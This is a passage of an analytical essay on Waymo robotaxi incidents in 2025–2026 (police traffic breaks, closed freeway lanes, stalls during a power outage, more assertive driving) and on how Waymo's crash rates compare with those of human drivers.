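Waymo updated the affected cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. In February it filed a recall covering 444 vehicles. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and doesn't always require owners to bring a vehicle in for repair. Waymo considered such encounters exceptionally rare, which may be true of a pickup towed backwards at an angle, but it did not say whether the update also helped with other vehicles that move in unexpected ways.

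### A police traffic break

On Friday 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were running a *traffic break* on Interstate 280 near San Francisco while debris was cleared from the road ahead. In this routine manoeuvre, patrol cars slow down in front of traffic and keep it behind them. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a driverless Waymo car edging towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer swerved into the gap, and the car went back to waiting with the other traffic.

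Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, gives a less flattering account and places the incident a few days later. In his version, the Waymo car tried to speed past the patrol cars as they were weaving between lanes, and tried to get round the officer who swerved in front of it. He asks whether the car can recognise the police when their lights aren't flashing.

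The reports describe only the car's movements, so we have to guess what the software predicted. It may have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic. Drivers of slow vehicles usually don't mind if others pass, but these officers were driving slowly to prevent anyone from passing. If the software's model left out that goal, or assigned it a very low probability, the software would have treated the gap as a chance to overtake.

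The car had to infer what the officers wanted in order to obey them. Most of the safety methods described earlier would not have corrected its mistake, because they are designed to prevent collisions. A car can keep a safe distance from two patrol cars while driving between them. A swerving officer would reduce a planner's confidence in its predictions, but the planner might respond by going around the officer as it would an erratic driver.

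The other drivers' behaviour was useful evidence. If each driver at the front of ordinary slow traffic has an even chance of taking an open gap, the chance that ten in a row all stay behind is about one in a thousand. This assumes that the drivers decide independently, which they would not if they copied one another. If the car had considered a police traffic break as a possible explanation, the waiting drivers would have made that explanation much more likely.

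### Closed lanes and the freeway order

To stay out of a closed road, the car must recognise from cones, signs and barriers that it may not use a lane. Failing to do this is a different kind of failure from wrongly inferring another road user's goals.

Waymo had already had this problem in the spring of 2026. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), passenger Elliot Slade said that his car drove through the cones on Highway 101 in May and then sped up. Waymo paused its freeway service that month. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones.

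Freeway rides resumed at the end of July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Waymo said it had improved how its cars drove around construction, partly through "advanced scene recognition" (quoted in Barmann's article). But on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The restriction covers both Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered work zones where people and equipment were present. He said the traffic break had also contributed to the decision.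 The main reason for the order was therefore the cars' failure to recognise closed roads, although the traffic break attracted more attention.

A car that misses a closure can also wrongly predict what people will do. Inside a work zone, workers walk across lanes and lorries reverse, which almost never happens on an open freeway. A car that hasn't recognised the closure will give these movements too low a probability. At 65 mph, or 29 m/s, it needs about 60 metres to stop even if it brakes immediately at 7 m/s², so it has little time to correct the prediction.

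Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said the entry on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It's hard to call them isolated when three cars entered the same closure and the company had already recalled its cars for a similar problem. As with the towed pickup, one gap in the software affected several cars.

The company also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order does not apply. It continued driving on surface streets and testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction. As of 18 November, the DMV had given no date for a decision.

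### Waiting for someone to confirm

A car that stops whenever it is unsure would have avoided the bus and the closed lanes, but it can block the road. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars that stopped at junctions added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

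In a post a few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that Saturday, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm a decision before proceeding. The outage caused so many requests at once that a backlog developed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

If ten remote workers each needed 30 seconds per request, together they could answer 1,200 requests an hour. At 600 requests an hour, most cars would get an answer almost immediately. At 1,500, the backlog would grow by 300 every hour, and a request made at the end of the first hour would wait 15 minutes. Relying on remote workers causes little delay when cars need help at different times and places, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once.

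The stalls during the outage are weak evidence about how well Waymo's software predicts other drivers. Drivers at a junction without working lights have to judge who will go next, which could have been a difficult test of goal inference, but Waymo's explanation suggests that many of the cars stalled because they were waiting for permission to proceed.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It planned to tell the cars about power outages so they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, told Reuters that regulators should also require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. A larger emergency could disrupt the phone network and create unusual situations at every junction, so the cars might send more requests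 for help while fewer got through.

Smaller stalls happen without an emergency. Potter mentions a passenger who reported being stuck behind a group of Waymo cars for 50 minutes. When all the vehicles in a queue run the same cautious software, each may wait for another to move first, as the wheelchair-like vehicles did.

### More assertive driving

In 2025, people in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's cars were starting to drive less cautiously. The Wall Street Journal reported that they were changing lanes and pulling away more like impatient human drivers. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company had been making the cars "confidently assertive" because they had to be in order for it to expand in a city with such busy streets. David Margines, another Waymo manager, argued in the San Francisco Chronicle that an assertive car is also more predictable, because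 it does what people expect of a driver.

Margines has a point, because a driver who reaches a four-way stop first and doesn't go leaves the others unsure whether to go ahead. Two of them may then start at once. Sun, Trautman and Murphey made a similar argument about robots that misjudge how willing people are to make room.

But some of the driving people complained about was illegal. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car that had made a prohibited U-turn in front of them, but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. In Austin, Texas, the school district reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed school buses stopped to let children on or off. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were running until the company fixed the problem. Waymo issued a software recall over the problem in December.

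Neither case proves that the new driving style was to blame. Passing a stopped school bus resembles passing the patrol cars, since there is often enough room but the law forbids it. Goal inference also matters less here, because the law requires drivers to stop whether or not they can see a child who wants to cross.

From outside the car, we can't tell whether more assertive driving comes from better predictions or from a greater willingness to take risks. In the left-turn example, the ego vehicle turned after three slight slowings, when its belief that the oncoming driver would yield passed 98%. Two different changes would make it turn after only two:

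| Change | Belief in yielding after two slowings | Belief needed to turn | Chance of conflict when it turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A better model of drivers, equivalent to doubling β | 99.8% | 98% | 0.2% |
| Halving the penalty for a conflict, from 100 to 50 | 97.4% | 96% | 2.6% |

Both cars turn at the same moment, but the second takes more than ten times the risk. The first row assumes that drivers really are that predictable. If the engineers only raised the planner's confidence, the true risk would be as high as in the second row. Waymo's statements about assertiveness don't distinguish between these possibilities.

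Waymo's published crash data are somewhat reassuring. In its first 71.1 million driverless miles, Waymo recorded 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, or 0.48 per million miles. By June 2026 the total was about 80 in 271.3 million miles. About 46 of those crashes happened in the last 200 million miles, so the rate fell to 0.23 per million.

Waymo's cars drove most of those later miles after they had reportedly become more assertive, so the change evidently didn't cause a large overall rise in serious crashes. But Waymo also expanded to other cities and changed much of its software during this period, so more assertive driving could have increased the risk in some situations while other improvements reduced it by more.

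### How Waymo compares its crashes with human drivers'

Waymo's best-known safety figure is that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over those 271.3 million miles. Its rate was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. That is about 182 crashes instead of the expected 1,023. The comparison works like this:

1. Waymo counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury and another road user or object touched its car, regardless of fault. It takes these from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies operating automated vehicles. It excludes cars parked in valid spaces.
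2. For human drivers, it divides the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported injury crashes by the miles that such vehicles travelled in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas.

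Without the third step, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%. A crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by total miles would make human driving look almost twice as safe. Waymo avoids this by counting the vehicles in crashes, for both its own cars and human drivers.

Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, sets out the method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently studied about 50 million miles and counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68%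 less often than human drivers*. The table's IIHS results by city come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

| City | Waymo's figure for injury crashes | IIHS figure for police-reportable crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |

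The two studies' results are fairly close for Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ widely for San Francisco. The studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both figures could be right. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was the same as its overall rate, 0.67 per million miles. The reduction there is so large because the estimated human rate is 6.71, more than three times the human rate in Phoenix.

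San Francisco accounts for over half of the injury crashes that Waymo would expect from human drivers, so the headline figure depends heavily on the estimated human crash rate there. If the true rate were half as high, the overall reduction would be about 76%. Without San Francisco, it would be 73%. The exact percentage is uncertain, but only a much larger error would eliminate the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

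### Empty cars and average drivers

A driverless taxi often has nobody in it, which lowers the chance that a crash will injure someone. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, about four-fifths of them Waymo's. Among the more serious crashes, 44% of those with a passenger in the car caused an injury, compared with 14% of those without. Driverless crashes injure someone less often than crashes of human-driven cars, and Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference.

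Jang compared crashes that had already happened, while Waymo's figure also reflects how often crashes happen, so the 42% doesn't measure how much of Waymo's safety advantage is an illusion. If all the driverless crashes had caused injuries as often as those with passengers, Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, still about 72% below the human rate. This correction is rough because trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route and time of day.

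The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace typical driving, but it doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver, the basis for the UN's "competent and careful" standard. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers from crash records because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

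Some of the remaining problems make Waymo look worse than it is. For example, human drivers crash more often late at night, and Waymo can't use the mileage data to adjust for time of day. If its taxis drive a larger share of their miles at night than other cars do, the human crash rate they are compared with should be higher.

### Which part of the car deserves the credit

Waymo's breakdown by type of crash gives some clues about where the difference comes from.

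| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With no other road user | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The largest share of the reduction came at junctions, where drivers have to judge whether others will yield. Jang found that collisions between a turning vehicle and an oncoming one made up a share of driverless crashes only 23% to 46% as large as their share of human ones. A language model classified the driverless crashes from the companies' own descriptions. The result held up in most, but not all, of Jang's checks.

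Better inference of other drivers' goals is only one possible explanation for the lower number of these crashes. A car could also avoid them by waiting for a larger gap, detecting the other vehicle sooner, never running a red light or taking routes without difficult left turns. None of these requires the car to infer whether an oncoming driver means to yield. Waymo's cars also have almost no crashes that involve no other road user. Avoiding those crashes doesn't depend on inferring anyone's goals, which suggests that attention, speed and control account for much of the advantage.

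Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo car from behind. In Jang's data, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front in about 12 serious rear-end crashes for every 100 in which another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two kinds of crash are equally common.

Even so, some of the car's decisions may contribute to it being hit. A car that brakes sharply for a harmless pedestrian makes a rear-end collision more likely, although the driver behind would usually be legally at fault. Jang looked for signs of this and found that in rear-end crashes, driverless cars were stationary at impact no more often than human-driven cars. This is a weak test of sudden braking, because a car that has just braked may still be moving when it is hit.

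The evidence is clearer that driverless cars are often stationary in other kinds of crash. When two vehicles travelling in the same direction scraped sides, the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for a human-driven one. Taxis stop more often than private cars to pick people up, which may explain some of the difference. The crash records alone don't show whether the driverless car was sensibly waiting while someone else made a mistake, or had been too cautious and stopped in an awkward place, forcing others to squeeze past.

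They also leave out many failures of prediction. The bus collision, the two collisions with the pickup, the entry into the Burlingame closure and the attempt to pass the patrol cars caused no reported injuries, so none would count as an injury crash. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where some of the most serious recent failures occurred. A car that blocks a junction for half an hour is not recorded unless someone crashes into it.

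An ablation study like Wang and colleagues' could show which part of the car matters most, but Waymo's total combines the effects of everything the company has changed over several years, including sensors, predictions, planning, routes and help from remote workers. To separate these effects, we would need results from cars that differed in only one of these ways.

That experiment would be slow to run on public roads. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a software version that drives 20 million miles would have about 13 injury crashes, and chance would typically change that number by three or four. Waymo would need about 1,500 injury crashes with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement at the usual level of statistical confidence. That would take about 2.2 billion miles per version, eight times the distance its driverless cars had covered by June 2026.
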